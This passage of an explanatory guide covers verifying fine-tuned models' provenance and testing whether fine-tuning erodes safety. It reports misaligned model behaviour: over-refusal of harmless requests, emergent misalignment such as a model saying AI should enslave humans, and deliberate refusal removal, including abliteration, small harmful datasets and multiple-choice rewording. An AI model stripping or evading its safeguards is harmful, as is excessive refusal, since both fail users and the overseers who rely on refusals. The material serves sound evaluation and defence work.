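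Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds per run, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Those were small models on one computer, and hashing takes longer for larger files. The restriction on developers is a bigger drawback. The platform currently supports only classification and regression on tables and images, so the software firm couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the platform a proof of concept. They say it reliably detects tampering, but they assess its security by analyzing possible threats and report no detection rates from attacks. Somebody who stole the signing key or escaped from the container could forge a record.

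*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach that needs no central training platform. The parties sign the hashes of their own datasets, code, settings and weights, and each record refers to the components it depends on. An investigator can then trace a deployed system back to its training data. But the result depends on the honesty of everyone who signed, and Safronov and colleagues stress that "trusted" in their framework doesn't mean "secure". If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, they have no procedure yet for withdrawing the signatures that depend on it. They also suggest saving time on very large datasets by signing only samples, which would leave changes outside those samples undetected. They present no measurements.

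Other designs rely on secure hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that shields a program even from the machine's owner and can sign a statement identifying the program. Atlas uses Intel's version to record a model's training and later use in a permanent log. Laminator uses one to produce signed "property cards" about a model's training and behaviour. AICert uses a trusted platform module, a chip that records which software a computer started with.

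| Design | Whom or what a verifier must trust | What the record covers | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The platform's operator and its key | Files, settings and environment of one training run | Few types of model; no custom code |
| TAIBOM | Everyone who signs a component | Data, code, settings, weights and deployed system | No procedure for withdrawing signatures |
| Atlas | Intel's processor | Training and use of the model | Specialised hardware; no standard AIBOM format |
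| Laminator | The processor's protected environment | Training, behaviour and statistical properties | Proprietary format; hard to add to existing systems |
| AICert | The security chip | Settings, dataset hashes and final weights | Little detail about what happens during the run |

AICert comes closest to what the insurer needs because it supports fine-tuning, though only in one predefined software environment. Vandendriessche and colleagues, whose own platform avoids secure hardware, object that designs relying on it add expense and tie users to particular suppliers, but they give no figure for the cost. They also note that researchers have repeatedly found side-channel vulnerabilities in Intel's protected environments, which let attackers extract secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Their objections are reasonable, but their alternative requires verifiers to trust whoever runs the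 platform. They suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back it. Secure hardware might eventually let such a platform accept developers' own code as well.

### Which parts of a card each method can confirm

| Card field | Signature | Lineage test | Attested training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Files match the signed release | No | Weights match the recorded output |
| Parent | No | Usually the family, not always the exact version | The exact file that went in |
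| Licence | No | Can reveal an undeclared parent whose terms apply | No |
| Fine-tuning data | No | No | The exact files, but not their quality or legality |
| Training method and settings | No | No | Yes |
| Prompt template | File unchanged since signing | No | Only if the record includes it |
| Test scores | No | No | Only if the test ran under attestation |
| Intended and excluded uses | No | No | No |
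| Known limitations | No | No | No |

Even an attested test score needs some care, because the publisher chooses the test and could run ten and report the best.

An intended use is a statement about the publisher's plans, so the insurer can't check it against the weights. It can only ask the software firm what it designed the model for and get the answer in writing. A list of limitations can mislead by leaving some out, even if every sentence in it is true. The card in the running example discloses that the model sometimes cites policy clauses that don't exist, but not that the model also gets cancellation dates wrong. None of these methods could reveal that omission, so the insurer has to ask the model about cancellation dates to discover it.

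## What does fine-tuning do to a model's safety?

The insurance model on the sample card answered more harmful requests than its parent, although the training letters contained nothing harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Both models complied with more harmful requests after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Refusals weakened most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

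In the same research, ten harmful examples were enough to deliberately remove a model's refusals, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a policy brief on the work. Other teams soon reported similar results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes one experiment in which chat models that had refused every unsafe instruction refused only about 1% of them after harmful training.

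A hostile modifier can strip out a model's refusals, but it is harder to establish how many an honest modifier removes by accident. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* studied a case close to the insurer's, training chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real customer-support messages about bookings. Before training, the models gave strong refusals to an average of 42.6% of a set of adversarial requests. Afterwards, the average was below 10%. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal details, which gives the software firm another reason to remove names and policy numbers from its letters.

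### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token influences the next. An answer that begins "I can't help with" nearly always continues as a refusal. In 2025 Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 study, argued with other colleagues that safety training mostly changes these first few tokens. Models that had never had safety training became much safer when the researchers started their answers with the opening words of a refusal. The researchers also found that ordinary fine-tuning changed the opening tokens more than later ones, and that limiting how much the opening tokens could change preserved more of the refusals. On this account, fine-tuning on the insurance letters weakens refusals because every example complies with the request from the first words.

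Another possible explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the network, which training for some other task could easily disturb. A model represents a request internally as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern of change in them. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction largely controlled refusal in 13 chat models. Suppressing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

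This account is disputed. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that could not cleanly separate the weight changes responsible for safety from those responsible for ability. Han and Takahashi measured how far the refusal direction had turned in 12 small models and found only a weak relationship with how much worse the models had become overall (a rank correlation of −0.23). In one coding model the direction had barely moved, yet the model lost 13.8 points across four kinds of test. The overall measure includes general knowledge as well as safety, so these findings don't refute the account, but they mean that a deployer can't rely on the direction instead of testing the model.

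A third explanation concerns the gradient, the adjustment to the weights that the training software calculates from each example. The adjustment that improves an insurance letter may partly undo the one that taught the model to refuse. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) found this kind of entanglement in medical training data, where most of the examples that improved medical answers also affected the model's truthfulness and avoidance of bias. This is only indirect evidence about refusals.

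In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's weights throughout training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on people's preferences for safe ones to get a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction for the weights. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. The weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. For most of that movement, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4, but it then dropped below 1 even though the weights were moving more slowly. A modifier who tests only a short trial run could therefore miss the larger drop.

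Wang and colleagues found the danger direction by training on example answers, the same method used for the harmless fine-tuning, but they found the safety direction a different way. Some of the apparent drift towards danger may just reflect the shared method.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) provides better evidence that the direction of a weight change matters. After harmless fine-tuning, a multilingual model's rate of unsafe answers in Korean, as labelled by a safety classifier, rose by 14.1 percentage points. Two random changes of the same size to the original weights produced no detectable rise. Applying only a quarter of the fine-tuning update still raised the rate by 4 points, with no detectable loss of ability at the task. So the model wasn't simply damaged, and anyone modifying a model can't assume that a small change to its weights is safe.

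These explanations are compatible. Conflicting gradients could push the weights in a harmful direction and disturb the network's representation of refusal, thereby changing the first words of an answer. None of the explanations yet predicts how much safety a particular model will lose.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it did so about 20% of the time. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, so the model had learned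 from the apparent intention as well as the code.

Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, in models as small as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI traced the effect to internal features that resemble a villainous character, and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it. More recently, the customer-support study added philosophical questions from Betley's research to its safety tests.

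Emergent misalignment matters to the insurer because bad advice can get into a training set by mistake. If many of the letters had misled customers about their cover, the model might have learned to behave badly on unrelated topics as well as getting some facts wrong. A test of only harmful requests could miss this, because Betley's model still refused many such requests. But the known cases all involve training data that is bad in some way, and there is little evidence that accurate letters would have the same effect.

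### An audit of public fine-tuned models

Most of these researchers fine-tuned the models themselves. Han and Takahashi, in a paper from November 2026, tested models that other people had published, the kind the insurer would download. They collected 2,688 derivatives of four small parent models, filtered them by documentation, and hand-picked a varied group from two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They deliberately included some models that their makers had meant to be unsafe, so the averages do not estimate how much safety a typical public model loses.

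The audit used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. About 40% of the prompts were used for the published scores, and the rest were used to develop a repair method. Five benchmarks tested safety, five tested cyber misuse, three tested whether models accept harmless requests, and two tested knowledge and reasoning. Three judge models labelled each answer, and the majority label counted. The table gives each model's change in score from its instruct parent, with scores on a scale of 0 to 100. A minus sign always means worse.

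| Model and purpose | Safety | Cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B (no instruction training) | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (conversation) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (calling software functions) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct (coding) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
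| CyberXP_Agent (assessing cyber threats) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated (refusals removed) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC (calling software functions) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (step-by-step reasoning) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Average of eight | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder (coding) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
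| hh_harmful (harm-related data) | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| DynaGuard (checking content) | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (calling software functions) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| Average of four | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

The Llama averages overstate the effect of fine-tuning because they include the first model in the table, which is the earlier model from which Meta made the instruct model, not a fine-tuned version of it. Han and Takahashi say openly that they included it, partly to see whether their repair method would work on it. Without that model, the average loss calculated from their table is 3.1 points for safety and 0.6 for cyber misuse.

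Two of the remaining seven models, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, may not belong in the comparison either. Han and Takahashi also measured how far each model's weights differed from those of the instruct model in one layer. The difference was 18.3% for these two and for the model without instruction training, but below 4% for the other five. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct were most likely made from the model without instruction training, in which case they never had the refusals they seem to have lost. Without all three, the average safety loss is 0.9 points, and resistance to cyber misuse improves by 5.6. Five models are too few to support a general claim, but the example shows how much the measured safety loss depends on identifying the right parent.

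The Qwen average is just as sensitive to which models are included. The four models show no average safety loss only because one, trained to call software functions, gained 18.5 points on safety. That model also became far more likely to refuse harmless requests. The other three lost an average of 5.2 points, with most of the loss in one model and little change in the other two. All four refused more harmless requests than their parent did, which a deployer would miss by testing only harmful requests.

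The scores also may not measure safety precisely. The "Abliterated" model, whose maker deliberately removed its refusals, lost only 1.9 points. Its parent had scored just 55.8 out of 100 on safety, so it may have had little safety to lose. All three judge models agreed on only 22% of the answers for which Han and Takahashi reported judge agreement. On HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the judges were told to count anything short of a clear refusal as compliance, and they counted one answer that was a string of punctuation marks. Some of the measured loss may therefore be incoherence. Every model also received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden other losses.

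For this reason, Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the changes as rough. Their data still support the conclusion that neither a model's stated purpose nor a safety note on its model card reliably indicated how it would score.

### The same training on different models

Public models differ in so many ways that an audit can't isolate what caused a loss of safety. SafeTune, the software library that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, allows a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned four instruct models on up to five kinds of harmless data, each time using LoRA adapters, one pass over the data and the same settings. They then averaged the refusal rates across seven sets of harmful requests.

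| Parent model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions (Dolly) | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

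Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less often than their parents, and the average fall was 23 percentage points. Fine-tuning on maths data did little harm to any of the four parent models, while general instructions, which look the most harmless, hurt all of them badly. The effect of coding data depended almost entirely on the parent. Llama-3.2-3B lost most of its refusals and Qwen3-4B lost almost none, so a modifier who tested only one of them could not have safely assumed that the other would behave similarly.

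These losses are far larger than those in Han and Takahashi's audit, but the two studies used different models, requests, judges and prompts, so the gap doesn't show that public models are safer than laboratory ones. Seth and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and results can vary between runs. That variation is too small to explain the general pattern, but it could account for a difference of a few points between two cells in the table.

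They also trained models for two specific jobs. One was a clinical assistant, trained on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87% to 57.5%. Testing only its medical knowledge would not have revealed the drop in refusals.

The other case is closer to insurance. A credit-risk assistant trained on 1,035 loan decisions lost only 4 points on general harmful requests. But when the researchers tested it with prompts written to draw out unlawful discrimination in lending, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%. Seth and colleagues describe refusals on these prompts as having collapsed to zero, but the original model had refused only 8.3%. Comparing the two models would have revealed the deterioration,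 but not that the original model was already unsuitable for the job.

### Larger and specialised models

Larger models can also become less safe after fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi tested four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and four of Qwen3.5-27B. The Llama derivatives lost an average of 8.4 points on cyber misuse but gained 1.4 on safety. The Qwen derivatives lost an average of 2.3 points on safety and barely changed on cyber misuse. Individual models again differed widely from the averages. A Llama derivative for programming puzzles lost 13.3 points on safety, while one that NVIDIA built to detect unsafe content gained 11.9.

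The largest audit, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), covers 100 models, some of them widely used medical and legal models and others fine-tuned by the researchers. Safety changed unpredictably after fine-tuning, and the researchers conclude that regulators and companies can't rely on tests of the parent model.

Medical models have been studied more than most, with mixed results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the models they were fine-tuned from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. For Google's MedGemma, the result depended on the size of the model. The paper suggests, based on UltraMedical, that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety if developers plan for it, but one successful family isn't enough to show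 which of its developers' choices made the difference.

A refusal test would miss some failures in specialised models. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The fine-tuned version did worse on all six measures, which included handling contradictory information, keeping priorities stable and treating demographic groups fairly. None of these involves a harmful request. An insurance model could fail in similar ways, such as by giving a different answer about the same policy when a customer sounds upset.

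### How much depends on the test

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure safety. After medical fine-tuning in the SafeTune experiments, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another standard set. A deployer who tested only with HarmBench would have concluded that the model was fairly cautious.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning could make the same model look safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark and the judge. One reason is that a model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" may lose the ability to write coherent paragraphs, and the judge then has to decide whether incoherent text is unsafe. Training for longer generally improved both performance and safety, whereas Wang and colleagues observed a steady decline. The two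 teams used different tasks and measures, so neither result supports a rule about how long to train.

The language of the test matters as well. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* examined Llama, Qwen and Gemma models fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. The effect on safety depended on both the language of the training data and the language of the requests, and in some combinations compliance with harmful requests quadrupled. The models' general ability did not predict these changes. An insurer whose customers write in Polish therefore can't rely on a safety test in English.

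There is strong evidence that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, because many teams have found this in models of different sizes and from different companies. The evidence on how large the loss usually is is much weaker. Figures range from almost nothing to more than 60 points, some models become safer, and no audit has used a random sample of public models. A loss is therefore likely enough that the insurer should test for it, but the insurer shouldn't assume that its model has suffered one or use other people's results to estimate its size. The training data offers some clues, since maths did less harm than general instructions in all four SafeTune models, but the results for code show that a pattern found in one parent model may not hold for another.

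## How is a fine-tuned model compared with its parent before deployment?

The insurer can measure the effect of fine-tuning by giving its model and the parent the same prompts and counting how often each fails. The result can be worthless if the insurer picks the wrong parent, runs the two models with different settings, relies on a judge model that treats their answers differently, or uses too few prompts to detect a serious increase in failures.

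### Choosing the parent

The insurer should normally compare the derivative with the instruct model the modifier started from, at the exact commit the modifier used. If the modifier started from a model without instruction training, the insurer should instead use the same laboratory's instruct model, since the insurer could have deployed that model rather than the derivative. A model without instruction training seldom refuses anything, so almost any derivative will look safe beside it.

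When a model is several generations down a lineage, comparing it with its immediate parent shows only what the last modifier changed. If each of four modifiers accepts a loss of 2.9 percentage points, the last derivative could be 11.6 points worse than the original instruct model, so the insurer should test that original model too. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which describes a method for making a model safer over repeated rounds of training, similarly measures any loss of helpfulness from the initial model, however many rounds have passed. For a merged model, the insurer should test every parent.

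### Running both models alike

Both models should run with the same prompts, template, system prompt, answer-length limit and numerical precision. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* shows why the template matters. The researchers trained small models to imitate larger ones on harmless data, with or without the special markers of a chat template, then tested them all with the standard chat template. On one set of harmful requests, a small Gemma model's failure rate was 16% before training, 19% after training without the markers and 51% after training with them. Because every test used the same template, the researchers could attribute the gap to the training.

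In the running example, the software firm replaced the parent's system prompt, so the insurer should run the comparison twice. The first run uses the same system prompt for both models, to isolate the effect of the new weights. The second uses the prompt each model would ship with, to show the effect of the whole change, including any refusals that depend on the prompt's wording.

Sampling settings also have to match, especially temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which makes a test easier to repeat, and Seth and colleagues built their library around this kind of fixed output. But if the product will run at 0.7, the insurer needs results at 0.7, where the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured how much scores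 varied by running the same model five times at that temperature. The insurer can do the same and average the five results for each prompt. It shouldn't count them as separate prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

### Four separate scores

The insurer can use the scoring method from Han and Takahashi's audit, which kept its four measures separate and gave equal weight to each benchmark within a measure.

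| Measure | Prompts | What counts as a failure | Benchmarks they used include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Requests a model should refuse, some of them disguised | Helping with the request | HarmBench, AdvBench |
| Misuse | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Giving usable help | CySecBench, RedCode |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound alarming | Refusing | FalseReject |
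| General ability | Exam and reasoning questions | A wrong answer | MMLU, BIG-bench Hard |

An insurer should add prompts about the misuse it is most likely to face, such as forging repair invoices or finding out another customer's details. It should also check that the parent scores high enough for a drop to be visible. The smallest Llama parent in the audit scored 16.9 out of 100 on general ability, and Han and Takahashi warn that this makes it a weak guide to side effects.

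An overall refusal rate can be as misleading as an average of the four. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 prompts about biological research. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable. Version 4.7 refused more of the harmless prompts, while its refusal rate on risky ones stayed at the maximum. A measure of how well the model distinguished harmless prompts from risky ones fell by about 65%. Someone looking only at the overall refusal rate would have thought the new version more cautious, and so perhaps safer. For this reason, Seth and colleagues exclude over-refusal from their safety score and warn against treating a higher refusal rate as certification.

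Counting refusals can also understate how many answers are safe. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests twice, by searching for refusal phrases and with Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, and in 92% of these the classifier rated the answer safe although it contained no recognised refusal. This might happen if a model changed the subject or described a danger in general terms. A model can also refuse most requests and behave very badly on the rest. After fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly examples, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini still refused often, but some of its other answers contained threats and sexual insults that the original model never produced. The insurer should therefore record how often each model fails and read the failures.

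### Testing inside the product

Customers will use the model as part of a product that may add a system prompt, filters, a database of policies, and a memory of earlier conversations. Any of these can change how the model behaves. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an AI agent's answers in 855 cases with and without stored memory, in settings such as a medical practice and a university registrar's office. Human reviewers labelled 83 answers unsafe without memory and 177 with it.

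The insurer should put the parent and the derivative into the product in turn and repeat the four tests. It still needs the results for the models alone, because a filter that blocks harmful answers can make the two look equally safe in the product even if the derivative refuses only half as many harmful requests as the parent. The difference would reappear as soon as someone switched the filter off or found a way round it.

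### When a model loses the ability to answer

A safety score can change because a model has become less capable. Researchers at Canada's National Research Council studied this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, published in June 2026. They objected that earlier studies fine-tuned models with more or less arbitrary settings, whereas a company would keep the version that performed best at its intended task.

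They fine-tuned four instruct models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings for each combination and testing the model after each of five passes over the data. They could check answers automatically for four of the datasets, which covered school maths, science problems with written reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, and true-or-false questions about a passage. They then gave every version 1,840 harmful prompts from established collections. The table shows the percentage of responses to these prompts that Llama Guard labelled harmful, for the version that was most accurate at each task.

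| Parent model | Before fine-tuning | Maths | Science reasoning | Multiple choice | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases, but by more than 3 points in only three. The two largest rises, for the Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions, are probably weak evidence about safety. Models trained this way often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. In another case, a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a killing, and Llama Guard labelled that unsafe too.

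A model can also appear safer because its output has become incoherent. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 5.2% after the true-or-false training, but this may not mean the model became safer. A model that writes only "True" or "False" can't explain how to do anything, and the researchers found incoherent output among the models trained on this task. A judge model that checks only whether an answer helped the user will pass every such reply. The model may give harmful answers again when a request suits its new format. Yuheng Chen and colleagues showed in 2026 that rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions could get past models' refusals.

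The Canadian researchers recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so garbled writing usually gets a high value. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* similarly counts a refusal as coherent only if its perplexity under the original model is below 50. Another remedy is to rewrite the safety prompts in the format of the training task. This problem is less of a risk for an insurer whose model writes whole letters than for one whose model returns a claim code.

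The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on maths was much safer than its parent on the harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench, but less safe on a set drawn from BeaverTails. A second judge, which assessed whether the model had complied instead of whether the answer was harmful, generally gave higher failure rates. A modifier could therefore report whichever combination of prompts and judge made its model look safest, so the insurer should choose both before seeing any results. The study covered only LoRA fine-tuning, English prompts and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so its percentages are a poor guide to other models.

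### An absolute score and a difference

The difference between a fine-tuned model's failure rate and its parent's shows what fine-tuning changed, but customers will encounter the fine-tuned model's own rate. In the table above, the Qwen3-4B model trained on science reasoning gave harmful answers to 14.2% of the prompts, about half its parent's rate, so it would easily meet a requirement to be "no worse" than its parent. The Llama-3.1-8B model trained on true-or-false questions was worse than its parent, but its rate was 7.8%, so an insurer choosing between the two on safety alone should prefer the Llama model.

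Showing that a fine-tuned model is no less safe than its parent means very little if the parent is unsafe. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* left Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 out of its experiments because, even before fine-tuning, the model refused only 16% to 18% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. A derivative of that model could refuse only one request in six and still be as safe as its parent. Any rule that relies on comparison has the same weakness. The EU's Code of Practice, as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, relaxes a duty to publish safety summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", but how much safety that guarantees depends on the reference model.

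An absolute score is difficult to interpret on its own because it depends on how hard the prompts are. A 6% failure rate could be excellent on cunning requests but poor on crude ones. Running the parent on the same prompts gives the insurer a baseline. The insurer should therefore limit both the derivative's failure rate and how far that rate exceeds the parent's, for example to 8% and 3 percentage points.

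### Checking the judge against people

Testing two models on four measures with several thousand prompts produces far more answers than a few people can read, so testers usually rely on a judge model to assess them. The judge can wrongly flag a safe answer or miss a harmful one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers it passes.

The only way to measure a judge's errors is to have people label some of the same answers. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that process audio, people labelled 500 answers without knowing which model had produced them, which defence it had used, or how the judge had classified them. The judge had missed 3 of the 186 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model clearly refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative.

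Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. One judge's safety filter also stopped it from assessing some of the bad answers. A single figure for agreement with people doesn't show these problems, so the insurer should report both error rates and the number of answers left unjudged.

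Errors distort a comparison most when they affect one model more than the other. Suppose the parent actually fails on 4% of the prompts and the insurance model on 6%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from either model. But the parent explains its refusals at length, as in the SARSteer example, so the judge wrongly flags 6% of the parent's safe answers and only 3% of the insurance model's.

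- Parent: 0.90 × 4% + 0.06 × 96% = 9.4% flagged
- Derivative: 0.90 × 6% + 0.03 × 94% = 8.2% flagged

The derivative now looks about 1 point safer than its parent, although it is 2 points less safe. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old correction from medical screening:

- True rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

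This gives (0.0936 + 0.94 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.94 − 1) = 4% for the parent and (0.0822 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 6% for the derivative. The correction works here because the insurer measured the judge's error rates separately on each model's answers. Using the parent's error rates for the derivative would have given the wrong result.

This has happened with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judge models mark two other models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judges put it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind because they were much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates increased the false gap to 22 and 33 points. Safety judges have the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared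 four of them with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy depended partly on which model had written the answer. Their overall accuracy was close to chance, but a deployer should expect better, because that figure comes mainly from answers to deliberate attacks, all of which another automated judge had already flagged.

Putting a model into a product can change the judge's errors as well. In the stored-memory experiment, the judge raised 35 false alarms without memory and 112 with it. According to the judge, unsafe answers rose by 20 percentage points, but the human labels showed a rise of 11 points.

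Using several judges helps only partly. When Han and Takahashi rescored the same answers with one judge at a time, the measured safety effect of their repair method sometimes changed from a gain to a loss. Their majority vote makes the result depend less on any one judge, but they had no human-labelled answers to check the majority against.

The number of labels needed depends on how precise the result must be. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels narrowed the interval around a model's score to 10 points, which is far too wide for a deployer who cares about a loss of 3 points. For a test of 500 prompts, it is more practical for people to read every answer the judge flagged (fewer than 100 in the example above) and a random sample of the rest from each model. If they read 200 unflagged answers from one model and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that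 no more than about 1.5% of that model's unflagged answers are harmful. If testers find that a judge is poor, or much better on one model than the other, Fiedler advises them to weaken their claims instead of searching for a more favourable correction.

### Testing whether the loss is small enough

Once the labels are reliable, the insurer has to decide whether a difference is small enough to accept. Suppose it runs both models on 500 harmful prompts and gets these results:

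| | Derivative safe | Derivative fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent safe | 462 | 18 | 480 |
| Parent fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 470 | 30 | 500 |

The parent fails on 4% of the prompts and the derivative on 6%. Before the test, the insurer set a non-inferiority margin of 3 percentage points, the largest loss it would accept. The observed loss of 2 points is within the margin, but a different 500 prompts might have given a loss of 1 point or 4. In the appropriate test, whose logic is described in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), the tester starts by assuming that the new model is unacceptably worse and passes it only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

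Only the prompts on which the models differ affect the calculation. Let b be the number on which only the derivative fails, c the number on which only the parent fails, and n the total:

- Observed loss: (b − c) ÷ n = (18 − 8) ÷ 500 = 2.0 points
- Standard error: √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(26 − 0.2) ÷ 500 = 1.0 points
- One-sided 95% upper bound: 2.0 + 1.645 × 1.02 = 3.7 points

The standard error measures how much the result would vary from one set of prompts to another. The upper bound is the largest loss that is reasonably compatible with the data. Since 3.7 is above the margin of 3, the derivative doesn't pass.

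Suppose the insurer instead uses 2,000 prompts and every count is four times as large. The observed loss is still 2.0 points, but the standard error falls to 0.5 and the upper bound to 2.8, so the derivative passes. The model hasn't changed, but the larger test estimates its loss more precisely, which makes a loss above the margin less plausible.

Using the same prompts for both models makes the test more precise, because a prompt that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. If the insurer had given each model a different set of 500, the standard error would have been 1.4 points, and the insurer would have needed about 920 prompts per model to reduce that to 1.0. A model card should give the two counts of disagreements as well as the totals, because a reader can't calculate the paired standard error without them.

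The size of the test should depend on the loss the insurer expects, because a model close to the limit needs more prompts to have a good chance of passing. If the derivative's true loss is 2 points, as in the example, it has only about a 63% chance of passing a test with 2,000 prompts, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,200. If fine-tuning made the model safer on some prompts and less safe on equally many others, so that its net loss was zero, about 360 prompts would be enough for an 80% chance.

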